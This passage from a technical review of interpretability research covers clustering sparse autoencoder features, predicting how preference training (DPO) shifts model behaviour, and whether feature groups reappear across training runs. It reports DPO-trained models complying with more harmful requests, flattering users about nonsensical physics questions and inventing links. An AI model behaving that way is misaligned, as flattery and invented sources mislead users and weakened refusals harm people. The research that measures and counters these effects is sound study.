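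NMI has no sign, unlike the phi coefficient. If one feature is active in half of the samples and another in exactly the other half, phi is −1 but NMI is 1. *ISBC* (2026), a study of on-off codes for text, therefore records the sign separately and clusters only positively related pairs. The Goodfire team describes no such step, so a cluster could contain mutually exclusive features. Grouping such features could help with continuous concepts, whose features often cover different parts of the same shape. The missing sign should seldom matter for rare features, because two features that are each active in 10 of 1,000 samples, and never together, have an NMI of only about 0.002.

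The researchers kept the 1% of pairs with the highest NMI as links. With 65,536 features, that is about 21 million links. They then ran the Leiden algorithm, which Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, introduced for finding communities, or densely linked groups, in a network. A common way to score a division into communities is modularity:

Q = Σ [L/m − γ(d/2m)²]

The sum runs over communities. L is the number of links inside a community, m is the number of links in the whole network, and d is the sum of the link counts of the community's members. The first term increases with the number of links inside communities, and the second subtracts roughly what chance would produce.

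The Leiden algorithm starts with each feature in its own community. It moves features one at a time into neighbouring communities when this raises the score, checks whether any community should be split, then treats each community as a single point and repeats. Traag and colleagues found that an older method, Louvain, could leave up to 16% of communities disconnected, and proved that Leiden's communities are always connected. A connected community is only one whose members are all joined by a chain of links, so two features at opposite ends of a chain may have little in common.

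The number of communities depends on the resolution γ. Suppose six features form two triangles joined by one link. The best division is the two triangles if γ is between about 0.29 and 2.33. Below that range, all six features form one community, and above it the triangles break up. *Correlation-based feature selection to identify functional dynamics in proteins* (2022) describes the same trade-off in biology, where a higher resolution gives more and smaller communities. The boundaries in *ISBC* also changed with γ.

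The Goodfire paper describes the clustering without giving its resolution setting, so the number of clusters partly reflects an unstated choice. After the team dropped clusters with fewer than four features, 814 remained. They average at most about 80 features each, which makes them much smaller than Li and colleagues' coarse clusters and larger than most hand-made supernodes.

### Comparing chosen and rejected answers

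The researchers count a feature as present in an answer if it is active on more than 1% of the answer's tokens. A feature scores +1 if it is present only in the chosen answer, −1 if it is present only in the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise. The cluster's score is the average over its features. An invented "refusal" cluster might look like this for one preference example:

| Feature | Active in chosen answer | Active in rejected answer | Score |
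|---|---|---|---|
| Apologies | 0% of tokens | 3% of tokens | −1 |
| "I can't help" | 0.5% | 4% | −1 |
| Safety warnings | 2% | 3% | 0 |
| Offers of other help | 0% | 2% | −1 |
| Legal disclaimers | 0% | 0.5% | 0 |

The cluster scores −3/5 = −0.6, so training on this example should make the model refuse less. The threshold stops a brief activation in a long answer from counting, and averaging makes clusters of different sizes comparable. But averaging also hides differences between features in a cluster. If half the features scored +1 and half scored −1, the cluster would score 0, the same as if no feature had changed.

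The team then looked for the parts of the dataset where each feature cluster's score was unusually high or low. They grouped the preference examples into 512 topics, or data clusters, using the total activity of each feature cluster across both answers. Grouping by the chosen-minus-rejected score would have been circular, because the topics would differ in that score by design. With total activity, two examples about weapons can share a topic even if the chosen answer refuses in one and complies in the other.

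For each topic and feature cluster, the effect is the average score inside the topic minus the average outside it. If the refusal cluster averages −0.30 on stories about crime and +0.02 elsewhere, the effect is −0.32. The subtraction removes biases that affect the whole dataset. For example, if chosen answers are generally longer, many features may be more likely to pass the threshold in them, whatever the topic.

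### The split-half check

To filter out chance effects, the researchers split the dataset into even- and odd-numbered rows, recomputed each effect on each half, and kept only the effects that had the same sign in both.

Requiring the same sign in both halves is a weak filter by itself, because pure noise meets that requirement about half the time. Of the 512 × 814, or about 417,000, combinations of topic and feature cluster, around 208,000 would pass even if every effect were noise. The researchers' ranking is stricter because it uses the smaller of the two effects, so a combination ranks highly only if its effect is large in both halves. They also required at least ten features per feature cluster and 25 examples per topic.

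The halves are not fully independent either, because Dolci contains many prompts written from the same template, and near-copies can land in both halves. Goodfire warns users of its public cluster viewer that the z-scores are inflated and useful only for ranking. The check also uses the same 814 feature clusters in each half, so it tests whether an effect is reliable but not whether the same clusters would form again.

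### Predicted and observed changes

The team had Llama-3.1-8B answer prompts from Dolci before and after DPO, and measured how much each feature cluster's activity changed. They then compared these changes with the ones predicted from the dataset. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9).

The researchers used a second method to look for changes tied to particular prompts, such as a model learning to flatter users only when they ask about physics. They clustered features with k-means instead of Leiden, once by the prompts that activate them and once by how their activity differs between chosen and rejected answers. They then tested which answer clusters shift when a prompt strongly activates a given prompt cluster.

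Here R² was 0.58, a correlation of about 0.76. The researchers expected a lower figure because a prompt cluster often covers only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 examples, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. But the two methods also cluster features differently, which may explain part of the gap.

### Measuring with a cluster and naming it

An R² of 0.9 is strong evidence that a cluster works as a unit of measurement. Its average activity in a dataset predicts well how that average will change when the model trains on the dataset. The prompts came from the training data, so the predictions may be less accurate for other kinds of prompts.

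The result is much weaker evidence about whether the clusters are coherent. DPO makes a model's answers more like the chosen ones, so almost anything that differs between chosen and rejected answers should shift in the expected direction. If training changed every feature by exactly half the predicted amount, the average of any set of features would also change by half its predicted amount, and even random clusters would give a perfect linear fit between predicted and actual changes. The researchers did not report results for random clusters or single features, so it is unclear how much the clustering improved the forecast.

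The cluster names are descriptions that GPT-5 mini wrote from examples of each cluster, and the researchers checked them by browsing examples. The R² calculation doesn't use the names, so it doesn't show whether they are accurate.

Evidence from outside the clusters supports a few of their names. The method predicted that DPO on Dolci would weaken refusals, and safety benchmarks that don't use features confirmed this. The rate of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 15.7% to 21.7%. It also rose in the three other models tested, one of which was trained on a different preference dataset. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* traces part of the problem to examples that present a harmful request as fiction, where the chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses.

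On the benchmarks, Llama also complied with 98.8% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones after DPO, up from 88.8%. The model had become less likely to refuse in general, so "refusal" describes the change more accurately than "refusing harmful requests".

Researchers can also find such examples without clusters. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used probes to trace a similar loss of refusals in OLMo 2 7B, then reduced it by removing the examples the probes flagged. Clusters may be more useful for finding behaviours nobody thought to look for, such as a preference for comic fan fiction in which a character's flatulence kills fish.

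### Formatting habits that move together

The researchers next tried to stop DPO from teaching particular behaviours. Formatting is an important case. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that could change a model only by turning sparse features up or down. They found that preference training relied heavily on features for style and formatting.

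In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the team targeted one of five habits at a time: bold text, em dashes, emojis, horizontal rules and tables. A simple text search can count all five, so no language model had to judge the results. The team tried four approaches:

- Filtering removes training examples, or individual tokens, that show the habit.
- Reward shaping adjusts the training objective so that the habit earns less credit.
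- Activation steering adds the habit's direction to the model's activity during training, so the model has less need to learn it.
- Inoculation prompting asks for the habit in the training prompts, then leaves that instruction out when the model is in use.

Reward shaping changes the DPO loss to −log σ(βM + λ(s⁺ − s⁻)), where s⁺ and s⁻ measure how strongly each answer shows the habit and λ sets the strength of the correction. The pressure to raise M is proportional to σ(−x), where x is the expression in the outer brackets. At the start of training, βM is 0, so σ(−x) is 0.5 without the correction. If the chosen answer has much more bold text and the correction adds 2, σ(−x) falls to about 0.12. The model therefore learns less from examples in which bold text could explain the choice.

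The researchers measured success as recovery:

recovery = (rate after ordinary DPO − rate with the intervention) / (rate after ordinary DPO − rate before DPO)

If emojis appear in 2% of answers before DPO, 12% after it and 7% with an intervention, the intervention recovers 5 of the 10 percentage points that DPO added, or 50%. If the intervention targeted bold text, that 50% is an off-target effect.

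All the methods had strong off-target effects. Filters that used a linear probe for one habit seemed to detect formatted text in general. This may be partly because some probes were inaccurate. On test data, the linear probes had F1 scores of 0.67 for bold text and 0.60 for tables, compared with 0.97 for emojis. The habits also tend to appear in the same answers, so a method that discourages heavily formatted answers will reduce several habits at once.

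Filtering and reward shaping based on sparse features had smaller off-target effects but also removed less of the targeted habit. The researchers attribute both results to feature splitting. For example, a feature for bold text in Markdown, a common formatting language, may stay inactive on tables and emojis, but also on bold text in LaTeX, which is used for scientific documents.

These experiments used one feature per habit, from a different set of dictionaries, rather than the 814 clusters. Using a cluster that contains all the bold-text features might remove more of the habit. But clustering by co-activation could also group those features with the ones for tables and emojis, which are often active in the same answers, and this might bring back the off-target effects. Repeating the experiments with whole clusters would show which effect is larger.

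### Four behaviours tied to particular prompts

The prompt-specific method also suggested four unwanted behaviours, all of which increased after DPO. The team tested each on 100 prompts and tried several ways to prevent it:

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | Best intervention | How the best intervention worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the benchmark that a description refers to | 8% | 25% | 23% | reward shaping on a cluster |
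| Fan fiction of the kind above (average content score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | removing examples by keyword |
| Invented links on sensitive topics (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 | removing chosen answers with links |
| Praising users for nonsensical physics questions (score from 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | reward shaping on a learned direction |

Only the fall in invented links was statistically reliable, and it reversed just 15% of the increase. It came from using a text search for web addresses, rather than any features, to find and remove 9,732 examples. The fall in physics flattery reversed about 44% of its increase, but with 100 prompts that could still be chance.

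The increases after DPO are useful evidence that the clusters pointed to real changes in behaviour. The failed interventions are harder to interpret because many used probes, steering directions or keywords. They show how hard it is to separate one behaviour from related ones, but provide little evidence about whether the clusters have the right members.

Two experiments tested clusters directly by removing the examples the clusters identified. Neither filter helped. Benchmark naming was 28%, compared with 25% after ordinary DPO, and the fan-fiction score was 3.91, compared with 3.87. The fan-fiction cluster may have missed some relevant examples, but the keyword filter barely helped either, so poor cluster boundaries probably don't fully explain the result. The researchers found a much larger set of similar stories in the supervised fine-tuning data. They suggest that the model had already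 learned to write these stories, and that related examples in the preference data strengthened the tendency.

More generally, they argue that the four behaviours each combine concepts. Flattery about physics, for example, combines a type of prompt with a way of answering, and the model may not represent that combination separately from flattery in general. On a broad set of sycophancy tests, the model already scored high before DPO, and its scores changed little afterwards. Reward shaping brought sycophancy back only to about its earlier level, and stronger settings reduced the model's accuracy on other tasks.

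Behaviours with more examples in the data were easier to change. Reward shaping with a direction for refusal cut Llama's harmful answers from 21.7% to 4.0%, but compliance with harmless requests also fell, from 98.8% to 84.4%. The team could also make the model much more playful, though this made it somewhat less accurate. These results fit the researchers' explanation, but strengthening a trait may be easier than preventing one. A fairer test would use the same method to try to prevent both a behaviour that is common in the data and a rare one that depends on the prompt.

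## Repeated runs: whether the same groups come back

Most of the groups described so far come from a single trained dictionary. An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If a researcher trains a second SAE with a new seed on the same layer of the same language model, any differences between the two dictionaries come from the SAEs' training. A "Texas" group that forms in one run but not in the next is weak evidence that the model itself has such a unit. The same is true of a group that forms only with a certain amount of training text or a certain dictionary size, since the researcher chooses both.

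Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that circuits built on features that change between runs are "inherently suspect". They acknowledge an opposing view that features are only a convenient way to break up a model's activity and that several incompatible explanations of one behaviour can coexist. They reply that even a convenient breakdown is more useful to science if its parts are stable.

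Finding the same group in repeated runs doesn't prove that it is coherent, though. Absorption lowers the training loss, so independent runs could all learn the same "US state" feature that fails to activate on "Texas".

### Pairing off the features of two dictionaries

The later version of the paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), defines a score for how well two dictionaries agree. It pairs each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other, and averages the similarity of their decoder directions:

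score = (1/n) · max Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_m(i))|

Here aᵢ is the direction of feature i in the first dictionary, b_m(i) is the direction of its partner in the second, and n is the number of features in each. The maximum is over all one-to-one pairings m. A score of 1 means the two dictionaries contain the same directions, in any order.

Suppose each dictionary has three features, with these cosines between them:

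| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Pairing A with P, the closest match, leaves B with Q and C with R, for an average of (0.90 + 0.30 + 0.70)/3 = 0.63. Pairing A with Q, B with P and C with R gives (0.80 + 0.85 + 0.70)/3 = 0.78. No other pairing does better, so the score is 0.78. A standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best pairing without trying them all. For two dictionaries of 65,536 features, this took Song and colleagues a few hours.

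The researchers trained seven kinds of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 16,384 features, 500 million tokens and three seeds for each kind. TopK SAEs scored about 0.80. They had chosen each kind's settings to maximise this score, so SAEs trained for other purposes may well score lower.

Similarity also varied widely with how often a feature was active. It averaged 0.51 for features active at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the most frequent ones. This matters for groups because supernodes often depend on narrow features, such as one for a particular city, and rare features are the least likely to reappear in another run.

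Song and colleagues also had a language model describe both features in a pair, then rate how similar the two descriptions were. They rated 20 pairs from each range of cosines:

| Cosine between the two features | Number of pairs | Similarity of descriptions (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.11–0.20 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.20–0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

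Most pairs are in the top range, so most descriptions probably still apply in a new run. But about one feature in six has a partner with a cosine below 0.58, and the two descriptions in each of those pairs were much less similar.

The score compares only directions, so two features can match well and still be active on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) found that in vision models, removing a feature had nearly the same effect on the output as removing its match for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the setting.

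A low score between runs doesn't always mean the features are wrong. In one synthetic test, Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features to learn 80 true ones. The learned features matched the true ones closely (0.95), but features from two runs matched each other less well (0.77). When an SAE has more features than it needs, it can represent one true feature in several ways that are about equally good, and different runs end up with different ones.

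### Features that reappear and features that do not

Comparing two runs can't show whether a feature missing from one of them is usually missing or was missing that time by chance. So in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random starting weights. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

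On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing unstable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. A supernode made of features with large effects may therefore be more stable than the dictionary as a whole, although nobody seems to have checked this.

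The two studies had conflicting results on which SAEs are most stable. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs agreed better across runs than standard ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that standard SAEs were more stable, with only 0.3% to 0.6% of their features unstable, though they reconstructed the model's activity less well. The studies used different models, settings and measures, and it isn't clear which of these explains the conflict.

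Checking stability catches one failure that description scores miss. Heap and colleagues found that features from untrained models can get high scores for their descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues saw this too, but very few features from their untrained model were stable. So if a language model groups features from an untrained network under a plausible name, that group should not come back in a second run.

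### More training data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues studied how much data an SAE needs. They trained four kinds of SAE on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million.

The smaller amounts of data were enough by many standard measures. Even at 5 million tokens, the SAEs came close to the reference SAE in reconstruction and in how accurately the single best feature detected a given concept. Description scores were sometimes higher with less data.

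The features themselves were much less alike. Ghosh and colleagues paired features twice, once by decoder direction and once by the encoder weights that determine when a feature is active. If both pairings chose the same partner, they counted the feature as having a counterpart. For a strict match, both cosines also had to exceed 0.7. For Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

| Training tokens | Counterpart, BatchTopK SAE | Strict match, BatchTopK SAE | Counterpart, standard SAE | Strict match, standard SAE |
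|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

(A BatchTopK SAE is like a TopK SAE but fixes only the average number of active features per token.)

A feature and its counterpart from another run can respond to unrelated text. In one pair with cosine similarities averaging between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature responded to medical topics, particularly cancer, and the other responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In a pair averaging above 0.8, both features responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

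Two dictionaries can therefore get similar scores on standard tests while sharing few features. This may be partly because the tests are too noisy to tell dictionaries apart, as Chanin's audit suggests. Either way, a good test score for one dictionary is little evidence that its groups would form again in another.

The figures may overstate the agreement. In two of the three published example pairs, the matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, changing the seed as well would probably lower the agreement further.

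### Larger dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 Small. The researchers checked whether each feature in a larger dictionary had a match in a smaller one, with a cosine similarity of 0.7 as the cut-off. In the dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 had no match among the 768 features of the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest features in the smallest dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3.

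Adding such new features to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstruction, but adding a feature similar to an existing one usually made it worse, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. The researchers therefore swapped these similar features in sets. They linked features across the two dictionaries if their cosine similarity exceeded the cut-off, then replaced all the smaller dictionary's features in a connected set with all the larger dictionary's features in that set. On average, these swaps improved reconstruction.

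This is close to exchanging groups between dictionaries, and it shows that a set can have a counterpart even when its members don't match one to one. But the sets depend on the cut-off, which was 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction also can't show whether a set has a coherent meaning.

Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square would activate two of them. A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square would activate only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, although it contains no new information.

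To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE approximated each direction using about four of its 2,304 "meta-features". A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. As a check, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's meta-features, and it picked out that feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

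The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so "Einstein" is not simply the sum of its listed parts. The check was also fairly easy, because the wrong choices were random features. Even so, the example shows why group membership can depend on dictionary size. A researcher with the larger dictionary has to decide whether "Einstein" belongs with scientists, Germany or famous people, while a smaller dictionary may have separate features for these and no "Einstein" feature to assign.

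Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that very large dictionaries separate such mixtures again. Leask and colleagues instead advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose one that suits the task. If they are right, researchers should report the dictionary size with any group of features they describe.

### Whether a group can be stable when its members are not

A group could come back even if none of its members does. Suppose the model uses a three-dimensional space for information about Texas. One run covers it with perpendicular unit vectors u, v and w. Another uses these three directions, which are also perpendicular and have length 1:

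(2u + 2v − w)/3, (2u − v + 2w)/3, (−u + 2v + 2w)/3

No feature from one run has a cosine similarity above 2/3 with any feature from the other, so none counts as reappearing under the 0.7 rule, even though the two sets of features span the same space.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features from one run occupied a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones, and this part was close to the one unstable features occupied in other runs. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked about as well on another. The researchers also tested synthetic data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but a learned feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

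The shared region has roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of GPT-2's 768 and contains every kind of unstable feature, so it is far too big to be a named group such as "Texas". The result shows that individual features can change between runs while the space they cover stays much the same, but it doesn't show that this happens to a named group.

Groups can also change between runs even if every feature reappears. If the clustering algorithm drew an arbitrary border between groups, a small change in the scores could move it.

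To test a group directly, a researcher would train two dictionaries and use the same method to group the features of each independently. The researcher could then compare the results in at least two ways.

One way to check whether the same groups come back is to compare their membership across two runs. The researcher pairs each feature in one run with a similar feature in the other, then checks whether features that share a group in the first run have partners that share a group in the second. Adjusted mutual information would measure the agreement. But this works only for features with a close match in the other run, and leaving out the rest would make the groups look more stable than they are.

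The other is to compare activity, which doesn't require the members to match. Suppose 90 of 1,000 blocks of text mention Texas. The first run has three Texas features, for cities, politics and sport, each active in 30 of those blocks. The second also has three, but they divide the same blocks into news, fiction and reference works, again with 30 each. Suppose every feature from one run shares ten blocks with every feature from the other. The phi coefficient for any such pair is then

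φ = (10 × 950 − 20 × 20) / (30 × 970) ≈ 0.31

If a group counts as active whenever any member is, both groups are active in the same 90 blocks, so φ between the groups is 1. The group is perfectly stable even though each member has only a weak match.

A high φ could also come from both groups being active mostly in a much broader context, such as American news. The researcher should therefore check that the first run's "Texas" group matches the second run's "Texas" group better than it matches the second run's "Oklahoma" group or random groups that are active equally often. Removing each "Texas" group separately and comparing how the model's answers change would then test whether the two groups also have the same function.

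### What researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether named groups of features, such as supernodes or clusters such as Goodfire's 814, form again in a dictionary trained with another seed, on other data or at another size. Results for individual features can't answer this, since a group may be more or less stable than its members.

In a synthetic experiment, Song and colleagues arranged the same number of true features into 100 clusters instead of one, and agreement between runs rose slightly, from 0.621 to 0.665. Clustered concepts may therefore be somewhat easier to learn consistently, but the researchers compared features across runs, not clusters.

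Other stability checks use a single dictionary. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues relied partly on purity, which can stay nearly the same when the clusters change almost completely. When they removed all the links from their graphs of nearby tokens, purity fell only from 0.757 to 0.754, but the adjusted Rand index between the old and new clusters was just 0.09. This index measures whether the same pairs of features stay together, and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical clusters.

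In a more informative check, the researchers rebuilt the graphs from new text (Python code), and the resulting clusters agreed with the originals at 0.944 on the same index. The groups therefore depended little on which of the two text collections the researchers used, but both sets of clusters came from the same SAE.

If an entirely different method found the same group, that would also be evidence that the group reflects the model. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, clustered positions in text without using an SAE. For 780,000 positions, they estimated how each of Pythia-14M's attention heads would respond if the training data gave slightly more weight to the token at that position. Positions with similar responses formed 510 clusters. One contained asterisks used for multiplication, and another asterisks used for formatting.

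The researchers then looked for matching features in SAEs for a larger model, Pythia-70M. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on that cluster's tokens and had low activity on tokens from other, randomly selected clusters. They found a match for 259 of the 510 clusters (51%).

This suggests that two very different methods find some of the same patterns. But the comparison is between clusters of text positions and single features, so it doesn't test groups of features. The rate is also hard to interpret. Gordon and colleagues point out that each position belongs to only one cluster, while several features are usually active there, so the methods could divide the same patterns differently. Using SAEs from another model may also have lowered the rate.

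They also tested whether the clusters held together in other models, which is close to the test that feature groups need. They took the clusters from Pythia-14M, measured how larger models responded to the same positions, and linked positions with similar responses. They then computed roughly what share of each cluster's links led outside it. In every model from 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this share was about 1 for random sets of positions and well below 1 for the clusters. But when they clustered the larger models from scratch, they found 241 to 358 clusters instead of 510. A group can therefore remain recognisable in a new model even if running the same method on that model would divide the positions differently.
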